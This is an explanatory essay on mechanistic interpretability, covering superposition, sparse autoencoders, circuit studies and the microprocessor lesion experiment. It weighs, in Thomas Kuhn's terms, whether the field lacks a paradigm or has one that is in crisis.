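# Whether mechanistic interpretability is pre-paradigmatic, and what theory it needs beyond sparse decomposition

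## Features, sparse autoencoders and what Kuhn meant by a paradigm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, and in most cases nobody knows what it is. The field's best-known method for finding out is sparse decomposition, which breaks a network's internal state into many candidate features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers disagree about whether the field has become a science with shared foundations, and whether sparse features are the right ones. Understanding this disagreement requires a few technical ideas and Thomas Kuhn's notion of a paradigm, which comes from the history of science.

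*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the field from other interpretability work by its focus on how a model solves a whole class of problems. Many earlier methods addressed why a model made one particular decision. One common mechanistic approach is reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. Much of the dispute over the field's foundations concerns the first step, because it is far from obvious what the parts are.

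### A car detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a convenient example in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its units, or neurons, responds to cars. It takes its input from units in earlier layers, and it looks for wheels at the bottom of a patch of the image and windows at the top. Here is the same idea stripped down to two inputs, with invented numbers:

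car = ReLU(1 × wheels + 1 × windows − 1)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Given a photograph of a car, the wheel unit might output 0.9 and the window unit 0.8, so the car unit outputs 0.7. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, so the sum is −0.1 and the car unit outputs zero.

The values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are activations, which the network computes for each image. The two multipliers and the −1 are parameters, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every image. The presence of wheels and the presence of a car are features, properties of the input that the network represents. The three units and the weights joining them form a circuit, which here computes something close to a logical AND.

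An ablation tests this account. If we show the network the car again and force the window activation to zero, the car activation drops from 0.7 to zero, as it should if the account is right. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that such results show a part was necessary under the conditions tested, but that on other inputs a different part might make up for the loss. Researchers therefore often run the opposite test as well, called activation patching. They copy an activation from a run in which the behaviour occurs into a run in which it does not, and check whether the behaviour comes back.

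So far each feature has had its own unit, but this changes in the next layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads its car feature over several units there that mostly respond to dogs. Units that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. Another one in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic units make circuits very hard to read, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

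A feature need not be a neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of the term. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat". The second, a property that humans can understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structures may use a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. Their working definition was the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and thought it unwise to commit to any definition yet. The field still has no agreed meaning for "feature", its most used word, and several of the later arguments depend on this.

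### Directions, and how to store three features in two dimensions

The activations of a layer with d units are a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The linear representation hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in this space and combine by addition. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

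Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, and a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They claimed only that the step from features to activations is linear; the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They also conceded that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, so the hypothesis is more open to dispute than its name suggests.

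It would seem to follow that a layer with d units can hold at most d features, since a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, and a network that tolerates a little confusion between features can use them. Superposition is the name for this arrangement, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Take a plane and draw three arrows of length one from the centre, 120 degrees apart:

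W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We store a set of features by adding up their arrows. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the point lies along it. The dot product of any two arrows here is −0.5, so every active feature also changes the readouts of the other two, an effect called interference.

| Active features (strength 1) | Stored point | Raw readouts | After ReLU |
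|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the plane can hold three features without error. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and no feature is recovered. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive most of the time and few are active together.

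The ReLU is essential. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result to show that the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, behaves like a sum of two parts. With all features equally important it is

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of arrow i. The first part falls as the network represents more features, and the second charges for interference. For the three arrows the first part is zero and the second is six terms of 0.25, or 1.5 in all. Dropping the third feature and storing the other two at right angles costs exactly 1. Shortening the three arrows brings their total down to 1 as well, but no lower, so a linear network never gains by superposition. Put the ReLU back, and with only one feature active at a time the negative interference costs nothing. The triangle's loss falls to zero.

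Elhage and colleagues then tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their toy model compresses n synthetic features into a layer of m units and is trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a set of learned offsets. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon interfere positively, by about 0.31 if they have length one. A ReLU alone does not remove this interference, but the network learned negative offsets that push small false readings below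 zero. Other settings produced triangles and tetrahedra, and the switch between not representing a feature and storing it in superposition was abrupt.

Theorists still work on this model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) separates partial superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions but drops some, from full representation, in which it keeps them all. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if the stored features fill the layer's capacity, they must fall into separate subspaces and be spread evenly within each, as the three arrows are in their plane. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same model, including its polygons, to test a method for finding structure in the parameters. These results are solid, but they describe a network whose features the experimenters made up. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how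 much carries over to real networks, and suspected that the polygons were partly a quirk of the setup.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a language model nobody has the list of features. But if each activation is the sum of a few directions from some long list, one can try to work backwards and search for a dictionary of directions that rebuilds the activations using few entries at a time. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form, which in slightly different letters is:

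Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

Decoder: â = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss: ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here a is the list of d activations that the language model produces at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder turns it into a much longer list z of m numbers, and the ReLU sets many of them to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. The decoder has one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to get â, a reconstruction of a. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the average loss over many activations.

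The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. It ties the SAE to the model under study; without it, an SAE that output only zeros would have the lowest possible loss. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values (none of which can be negative) times a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Suppose the decoder has already learned the three arrows, and the activation to rebuild is (1, 0). The code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds it exactly, but so do (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4), because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. All three codes have zero reconstruction error, but their sums are 1, 4 and 13, so the penalty is lowest for (1, 0, 0), in which only one latent is active.

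The penalty pulls every active latent below its true value. In the same example, with λ at 0.2, the loss is lowest when the first latent is 0.9 instead of 1. A larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions, and no value of λ is right for every purpose. Training could also shrink the penalty without making the codes sparser, by doubling the length of the decoder's directions and halving the latents, so implementations often fix that length. Some variants produce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero.

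A deeper worry is that an SAE can learn a dictionary entry that matches no feature in the model. Suppose the first two features often occur together. Their sum is an arrow of length one pointing midway between them. The code (1, 1, 0) rebuilds it at a penalty of 2λ, but an SAE with a spare dictionary entry could point that entry midway and reduce the penalty to λ. The loss is then lower with an entry for the pair, even though the model that produced the activations has no such feature. Zhao makes a related point, that when two features always occur together no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them, and regards an SAE's dictionary as a proposal that still needs testing. It is therefore useful to distinguish a "latent", an entry in the SAE's dictionary, from a "feature", something the model itself represents.

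The proposal is hard to test because, as Shu and colleagues note, there are no correct labels to compare it with. Researchers usually name a latent by reading the text that activates it most or checking which output words it makes more likely. To judge the SAE as a whole, they count how many latents fire at a time, and they put the rebuilt activations back into the language model to see how much its predictions change.

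A transcoder has the same sparse middle as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output of one of the model's components from that component's input, so it imitates a step of computation instead of reconstructing a single state. Feature splitting occurs when researchers enlarge the dictionary and several narrower latents replace one latent, such as when latents for separate breeds replace a latent for dogs. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent doesn't fire because a more specific one already covers the case. For example, a dog latent doesn't fire on poodles because a poodle latent is active.

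### Kuhn's account of how a science matures

Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, spent 1958–59 among social scientists and noticed how much they argued about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists seldom had such arguments, and he doubted that this was because they had firmer answers. His explanation was that a mature science has paradigms. This became the central idea of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962), which defines paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements that for a time provide model problems and solutions".

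A science without a paradigm is in its pre-paradigm period. Kuhn's best-known example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some experimenters treated attraction as fundamental and attributed repulsion to mechanical rebounding. Others considered the two equally basic. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, which explained conduction well but attraction and repulsion rather poorly. With no agreement on which facts mattered, researchers collected whatever was easy to find, and each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and made real discoveries. The Leyden jar, for example, an early device for storing charge, came out of the fluid school's attempt to bottle the fluid.

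Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did much to win the next generation over to his theory of electricity, and the rival schools faded. His theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn thought this was typical of a new paradigm, which has to look better than its competitors but never explains all the facts.

Once a field has a paradigm, its researchers do what Kuhn called normal science, which he described as puzzle-solving. They take the foundations for granted, measure the quantities that matter under the paradigm, bring its predictions closer to observation, and extend it to new cases. Kuhn acknowledged that this work is narrow, but the narrowness lets researchers study details in a depth that nobody reaches while still arguing over first principles. He quoted Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than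 from confusion." Coulomb's work on electrical force shows how prior theory guides measurement. He found his law with an apparatus built to measure the force between point charges, a design he chose because he already believed that particles of electric fluid act on one another at a distance. Earlier researchers, using ordinary balances, had found no simple regularity.

Research under a paradigm eventually produces anomalies, findings that violate what the paradigm leads researchers to expect. Researchers resolve most anomalies through ordinary work. When they repeatedly fail to resolve one, a crisis may follow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes as a loss of confidence in the paradigm's ability to solve its most worrying puzzles. A crisis usually precedes a scientific revolution, in which the community adopts a new paradigm. Optics changed paradigms twice,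 from Newton's particles to waves in the nineteenth century and then to photons early in the twentieth.

Kuhn loosened this scheme in a 1969 postscript. He wrote that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but is not strictly required, and that a revolution may involve a community of fewer than 25 people. He also stressed that scientists with the same values can disagree about how bad an anomaly is. Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected normal research to resolve it. A list of anomalies therefore cannot show that a field is in crisis unless we also know how seriously its members take them.

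The postscript also addresses confusion over the word "paradigm". A sympathetic reader had counted at least 22 different uses of it in the book, and Kuhn reduced them to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything members of a scientific community share, including their formulas, their beliefs about what the world contains, their standards for a good theory, and their stock of solved problems. He renamed this the disciplinary matrix. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one of those solved problems, which later work imitates. He called this an exemplar. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see the ball's motion as similar to a pendulum's. Huygens solved the problem of a solid, extended pendulum by treating it as many of Galileo's pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli then treated water running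 out of a tank in the same way and worked out its speed. Kuhn thought that scientists learn their trade mostly by copying examples like these, and less from stated rules.

A community can agree on some things and disagree on others. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared tools such as combining weights but disagreed, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms exist. Kuhn also withdrew his simple view that only mature fields have paradigms. He decided that the early schools had them too, and that a field matures when it acquires a new kind of paradigm, one that identifies hard puzzles, provides clues to their solution, and gives capable researchers assurance of success.

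Interpretability researchers, including Olah and colleagues, have borrowed this vocabulary for their own field. Mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm in the broad sense if its members share concepts, methods and standards of success, and in the narrow sense if they have an achievement that others can copy with a fair expectation that it will work. The chemists' disagreement over atoms suggests that the field may not need an agreed definition of a feature to have either kind of paradigm.

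The other question is which theoretical primitives, if any, an explanation of a neural network needs beyond those of sparse decomposition. A science's theoretical primitives are the basic kinds of object and relation it uses to state its explanations. Sparse decomposition supplies only directions that are active or inactive and that add together.

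## The view that the field has no paradigm yet

The claim that interpretability lacks a paradigm goes back to *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues. They found that Thomas Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields fitted interpretability uncomfortably well, because researchers did not agree on what they were studying, how to study it, or how to judge the results. The essay quoted an interview with the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

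A particular difficulty was that researchers had no shared way to judge results. Those with a background in deep learning wanted benchmarks that would score interpretability methods, while those from human–computer interaction wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues thought that such standards tend to measure whether a method is useful, and they wanted to know whether its findings are true. Their 2020 essay was about interpretability in general, and mechanistic interpretability grew largely out of that essay and its sequels. Their judgment that the field had no paradigm therefore does not automatically apply to mechanistic interpretability.

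### Small claims that can be wrong

Their remedy was to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make falsifiable claims about small parts of it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

The model case was the curve detectors of InceptionV1, units in an early layer that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. Images optimised to excite such a unit come out as curves, and the photographs that excite it most contain curves. Given artificial curves, it fires only for those near its own orientation. If one rotates a photograph, one detector gradually stops firing and the next starts. The incoming weights implement a method for detecting curves, and the later units that use the detectors respond to shapes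 such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how it works, and got units that behaved much like the trained ones. They admitted that many of the smaller weights remained unexplained, and that the units might occasionally respond to something else.

A claim about a circuit is rigorous but covers very little of what a model does. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits, but they did not show this.

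The essay also made three deliberately speculative claims: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal. The precedent was Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, two of which were roughly right and one badly wrong. Although the essay found that the field had no paradigm, it supplied materials for one, including a worked example for others to copy.

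### Numbers that mislead a young field

Olah and Jermyn argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that because interpretability lacks a paradigm, its researchers should be wary of summary statistics. They illustrated the danger with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look nothing alike when plotted. Researchers in a mature field know from experience what their standard measurements leave out. Olah and Jermyn complained that in some interpretability papers, researchers define a metric, claim that it tracks an interesting property, and then measure it very carefully without establishing that it does.

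When they tried a variant of the sparsity penalty called tanh regularisation, the summary statistics looked promising. They did not realise that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features.

Researchers can use a single number to decide between two known hypotheses, such as general relativity and a specific rival theory of gravity, but it helps them much less when they don't yet know what the hypotheses are. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, however good the measurements were.

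To tell a real qualitative finding from a pretty picture, Olah and Jermyn proposed looking for what they called the signal of structure. This is a pattern that is too intricate to be noise and cannot have come from the instrument or any other outside source. It must therefore reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope pass this test, and so do the weights between curve detectors. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's decision, fail it because much of their structure comes from the original photograph.

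The test can show that something is there, but not what it is. It is also harder to apply to a sparse autoencoder than to a set of weights. The passages that activate a latent may share a striking theme, but that theme could come from the text rather than from the model, just as the outlines in a saliency map come from the photograph.

### Looking for Donkey Kong transistors

Researchers who lack a concept can mistake a unit that tracks it for a polysemantic one. In a thought experiment known among interpretability researchers, a network has a unit that tracks entropy, but the people studying it have never heard of entropy. They see the unit's activation rise when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so they conclude that the unit is polysemantic.

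Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment of a similar kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers understand completely. An earlier project had photographed the chip and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and analysed recordings of its activity with standard neuroscience methods, as if the chip were a brain.

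One of these methods was the lesion study. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The chip's transistors implement simple functions like addition, and some games happen to depend on a particular transistor while others don't, so it would be wrong to call any of the 186 a Donkey Kong transistor.

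The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors have no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections, but in one game it missed that the accumulator, which holds results, influences the registers. Jonas and Kording also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rebuilds activity by adding up learned patterns in positive amounts. Some of its six patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct but explained very little about how the chip processes information.

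This is uncomfortable for interpretability researchers, because ablating a unit is the same kind of experiment as disabling a transistor. But Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and interpretability researchers can do something close to that. They often build test inputs from templates with slots to fill, so that they control precisely what changes (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*).

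Jonas and Kording also remarked that better theory would have helped, because they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. This supports the search for new theoretical primitives, since a method that finds only patterns of activity may never lead researchers to the concept of an adder. I think it gives less support to the claim that the field has no paradigm. Neuroscientists already shared the methods that failed on the chip and taught them to their graduate students, so agreeing on methods doesn't guarantee finding the mechanism.

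### Three candidates

Some researchers call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic because they find none of the candidate paradigms good enough. They judge each candidate by how well supported it is, how widely it applies and how much new work it makes possible.

The most rigorous candidate for a paradigm is Anthropic's 2021 algebraic description of the transformer, the architecture of most current language models. It splits each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, into one part that determines which tokens the head reads from and another that determines what it copies. The mathematics is sound and applies to transformers of every kind, but it describes them at too low a level for us to determine, for example, whether a model has goals.

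The linear representation hypothesis is closer to the right level for a paradigm, but it makes few predictions that could show it to be wrong. If a researcher looks for a concept's direction and fails to find it, the fault may lie with the data, the model or the choice of concept. Researchers therefore tend to count successes as evidence for the hypothesis without counting failures as evidence against it.

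The superposition hypothesis has led to much new work, including most of the work on SAEs. The main evidence for it is that polysemantic neurons are widespread, but Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes. A network might store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons, or noise during training might lead it to spread redundant copies of a feature over several neurons. The success of SAEs doesn't settle the question either, because an SAE might only be sorting activations into clusters. If a model represented animals by leg length and tail length, and the data contained only horses, lizards and guinea pigs, an SAE could learn a latent for each animal and miss both properties the model uses.

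These are good reasons to be dissatisfied with the candidates, but Kuhn required less of a paradigm. His test is whether a community adopts a framework and works within it, and Franklin's framework had a serious gap too.

### Who uses the label

Bereska and Gavves call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive, reflecting the pre-paradigmatic state" of mechanistic interpretability. They also criticize the field for cherry-picked results, a lack of rigorous evaluation, and terminology that isolates it from neighbouring fields, such as "polysemanticity" for what other researchers discuss as distributed representations. Yet in the same review they count mechanistic interpretability as one of four "interpretability paradigms", using the word to mean little more than an approach.

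A year later, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people often call the field pre-paradigmatic. They cited Bereska and Gavves, and pointed to the field's unsolved foundational problems and published criticism of its methods and results. By then the label was common enough that Sharkey (2025) argued against it in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*.

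Three papers from 2026 repeat, in more specific terms, much of what *Zoom In* said about definitions and evaluation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and notes that its community has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says interpretability as a whole is not yet fully mature and lacks agreed standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says the field's scope and standards are still evolving. None of these statements uses Kuhn's term.

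### Kuhn's marks, one by one

The best reason to doubt that the field is pre-paradigmatic is how much shared material a newcomer now finds. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), work in the field typically centres on features, circuits and universality, the three speculative claims of 2020. Barez and colleagues offer readers core hypotheses, textbook cases and code notebooks that reproduce key findings. In 2025 a machine-learning journal published a list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and EleutherAI. They would have struggled to write it without agreeing on what they were studying.

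Shared concepts are one of Kuhn's marks of a paradigm, but interpretability researchers share some terms without agreeing on what they mean. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve. Early chemists could rely on combining weights while they argued about atoms, but it is not clear that interpretability has a measurement that plays the same role.

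The field comes closer to having a paradigm in its methods. Researchers across the field use ablation, patching and SAEs, and those who take sparse decomposition for granted and work on better SAEs are doing something very like normal science. Some of the six research orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish are closer to a division of labour than to Kuhn's rival schools of electricity, since a person who studies how models learn need not disagree with one who automates the search for circuits. The split between researchers who want a complete understanding of a model and those who want help with particular safety tasks is more serious, because the two groups would judge the same result differently.

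The field's standards are its weakest point. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of interpretability methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three criteria. SAEs get a "maybe" for falsifiability and predictability and fail on reproducibility. These ratings are one group's judgement, but others have reached similar conclusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the state of interpretability to the replication crisis in psychology, where questionable research practices produced many false positives, and suggests that the field can now begin to build its own safeguards. Barez and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluation, a sign that the field has not yet settled on one.

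The field has several exemplars, and researchers copy them. One well-known study traced how a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Bereska and Gavves list similar circuit studies of Python documentation and of the choice between "a" and "an". But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* observes that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A capable researcher who picks such a task can expect to find something, but nobody can offer the assurance Kuhn expected of a mature field when the task is to explain an arbitrary behaviour of a large model.

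## The view that the field has a paradigm and that it is in crisis

In June 2025 Lee Sharkey published *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a blog post based on a talk he gave at Google DeepMind. He argued that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, because it adopted one from older disciplines, and that the part of the field built on sparse autoencoders had recently entered a crisis. He used "paradigm" to mean a field's concepts, methods and standards, which is close to Kuhn's broad sense of the word. He called his own argument vague and handwavy.

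### An inheritance from neuroscience

The older disciplines are computational neuroscience, which models how brains process information, and connectionism, the school of cognitive science that explains thought in terms of networks of simple units. Sharkey traced four of interpretability's central ideas to them: that networks represent things, that a representation can spread across many neurons, that representations can overlap and add up linearly, and that networks build abstract representations on top of simpler ones.

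The methods also have precedents in neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel showed in 1959 that individual neurons in the visual system respond to specific stimuli, and interpretability researchers do much the same when they collect the inputs that most activate a unit. Neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain, or stimulate neurons with light, to see what changes. They also developed sparse coding, a precursor of the SAE. The standards for a publishable result look alike as well. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported a Donald Trump neuron in an artificial network.

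Sharkey thought this inheritance was unfortunate because computational neuroscience has made rather slow progress. But researchers' dissatisfaction with their paradigm doesn't mean the field lacks one.

Kuhn's later views weaken this last step. He came to think that even immature fields have paradigms, so inheriting concepts, methods and standards is not enough to make a field mature. These must also give capable researchers good reason to expect success, and Sharkey's complaint about the slow progress of neuroscience is a reason to doubt that they do.

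### Two waves

Sharkey distinguished smaller paradigms within the inherited one and called them waves. Each wave has its own concepts, methods and standards, and can go through a crisis while the larger paradigm stays in place. This fits Kuhn's remark that a revolution may involve only a couple of dozen people.

The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine-learning researchers doubted that deep networks had any intelligible structure inside, so finding and documenting some was itself a contribution. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know why image classifiers worked so well, and they visualized what the intermediate layers of one classifier responded to. Sharkey saw the claims that Olah and colleagues made about features and circuits in 2020 as old ideas from neuroscience applied to deep networks.

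Polysemantic neurons ended the first wave. As far as Sharkey knew, researchers first identified them in deep networks in 2016, and two years later Olah was the first to stress how much trouble they caused. Neuroscientists had observed similar neurons perhaps as early as 1998 and called the phenomenon mixed selectivity. On this account, interpretability researchers ran into a crisis because they had not imported enough of the paradigm they were already working in.

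That is a problem for the larger claim. People trained in neuroscience's paradigm would have expected a neuron to respond to several unrelated things. If this surprised interpretability researchers, they had probably adopted some of neuroscience's ideas without the education that normally comes with them.

The second wave began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published their toy models of superposition. Researchers soon turned to sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and began studying directions instead of single neurons. Sharkey again found precedents in neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field had published on sparse coding in 1996 and 1997.

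Much of the work that followed looks like normal science. Researchers searched for latents with one clear meaning, and Anthropic found a famous one in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Jang recounts in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* that this latent responded to text that named or merely described the Golden Gate Bridge, and even to images of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers boosted the latent, the model brought up the bridge unprompted, and at extreme values it claimed to be the bridge.

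Researchers also solved puzzles that the method had created. After they discovered shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty lowers the activations of active latents, they quickly proposed many new SAE designs, including TopK. They could fix shrinkage without questioning superposition or sparse dictionaries.

### Seven anomalies

Other problems proved more stubborn. Sharkey listed seven that the second wave had left unsolved, or had solved only in part and in ways that do not fit together:

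1. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey came to believe that many of the field's other conceptual troubles follow from this one.
2. Some features seem to need several dimensions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and researchers have no general way to identify such features or to tell where one stops and another starts.
3. The framework does not explain why features lie where they do. Superposition gives a reason for crowding features together at odd angles, but no reason for putting Monday next to Tuesday.
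4. A small dictionary misses features, while the latents of a larger one are not atomic, which means that researchers can break them down further.
5. Feature splitting and feature absorption suggest that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.
6. It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads. A network might be said to have a feature if a linear readout can recover it from some layer, but then one has to decide what to say when only a nonlinear readout can.
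7. Latents have given mixed results when researchers tried to use them for practical tasks.

Only some of these are anomalies in Kuhn's sense. The framework did not lead anyone to expect the circle of weekdays or feature absorption, but the missing definition of a feature is a conceptual gap that was there from the start. However, Kuhn came to think he had paid too little attention to inconsistency as a source of crisis. Sharkey complains of such inconsistency among the partial solutions for multi-layer representations.

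### Why 2025

Sharkey dated the crisis by a change in the field's mood. He felt that more and more people in the field were willing to voice discontent and question its basic assumptions, especially after Google DeepMind published disappointing results with SAEs in March 2025, which he called the straw that broke the camel's back. The anomalies alone do not explain the date, because researchers had already described feature splitting in 2023 and absorption in 2024.

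Sharkey's summary of Kuhn lists another symptom of crisis, that researchers turn to philosophy, and some in mechanistic interpretability did. In May 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* offered a formal account of the kind of explanation the field should seek. Williams and colleagues published their call for philosophers to become the field's ongoing partners in June, the same month as Sharkey's post.

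Such symptoms cannot show whether the field is in crisis or immature, because people in a pre-paradigm period also argue about fundamentals. Jang, who accepts Sharkey's account, illustrates the crisis with a remark made at the NeurIPS conference that researchers are still asking what it means to have an interpretable AI system. The same remark could be used to argue that the field is pre-paradigmatic.

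The difference is what came before, since a crisis has to interrupt a period of normal science. People who work on SAEs had such a period from 2022 to 2025, and the quick repair of shrinkage is good evidence of it. Sharkey's case for a crisis in the second wave is therefore stronger than his case for an inheritance from neuroscience and does not depend on it.

Sharkey did not claim that everyone felt the crisis. Some researchers remained committed to the second wave, and he praised their recent work. Kuhn thought a community benefits from this kind of split, because science would cease if all its members treated each anomaly as a crisis, and there would be few or no revolutions if none ever did. Sharkey suggested parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations, as a possible source of a third wave, but he said it did not yet deserve that name.

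### Which field it belongs to

Sharkey conceded that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic depends on which larger field one takes it to be part of. He wrote that it shares the paradigm of neuroscience and connectionism if it is a branch of them, but that within machine learning it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because it has had to fight for recognition there and is still establishing an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. He considered both perspectives valid and attributed his own preference to his path into the field. He first called the post's argument "directionally true" and later changed this to "directionally (subjectively) true".

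Kuhn's postscript suggests a less subjective way to decide whether a field has a paradigm. He held that a paradigm governs a group of people before it governs a subject, so the first step is to identify the group by looking at which researchers attend the same conferences, share drafts and cite one another. He added that able scientists often belong to several groups at once.

Much of this history comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024). Many of the people who called their work mechanistic came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk that understanding them better could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Popular guides for newcomers often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

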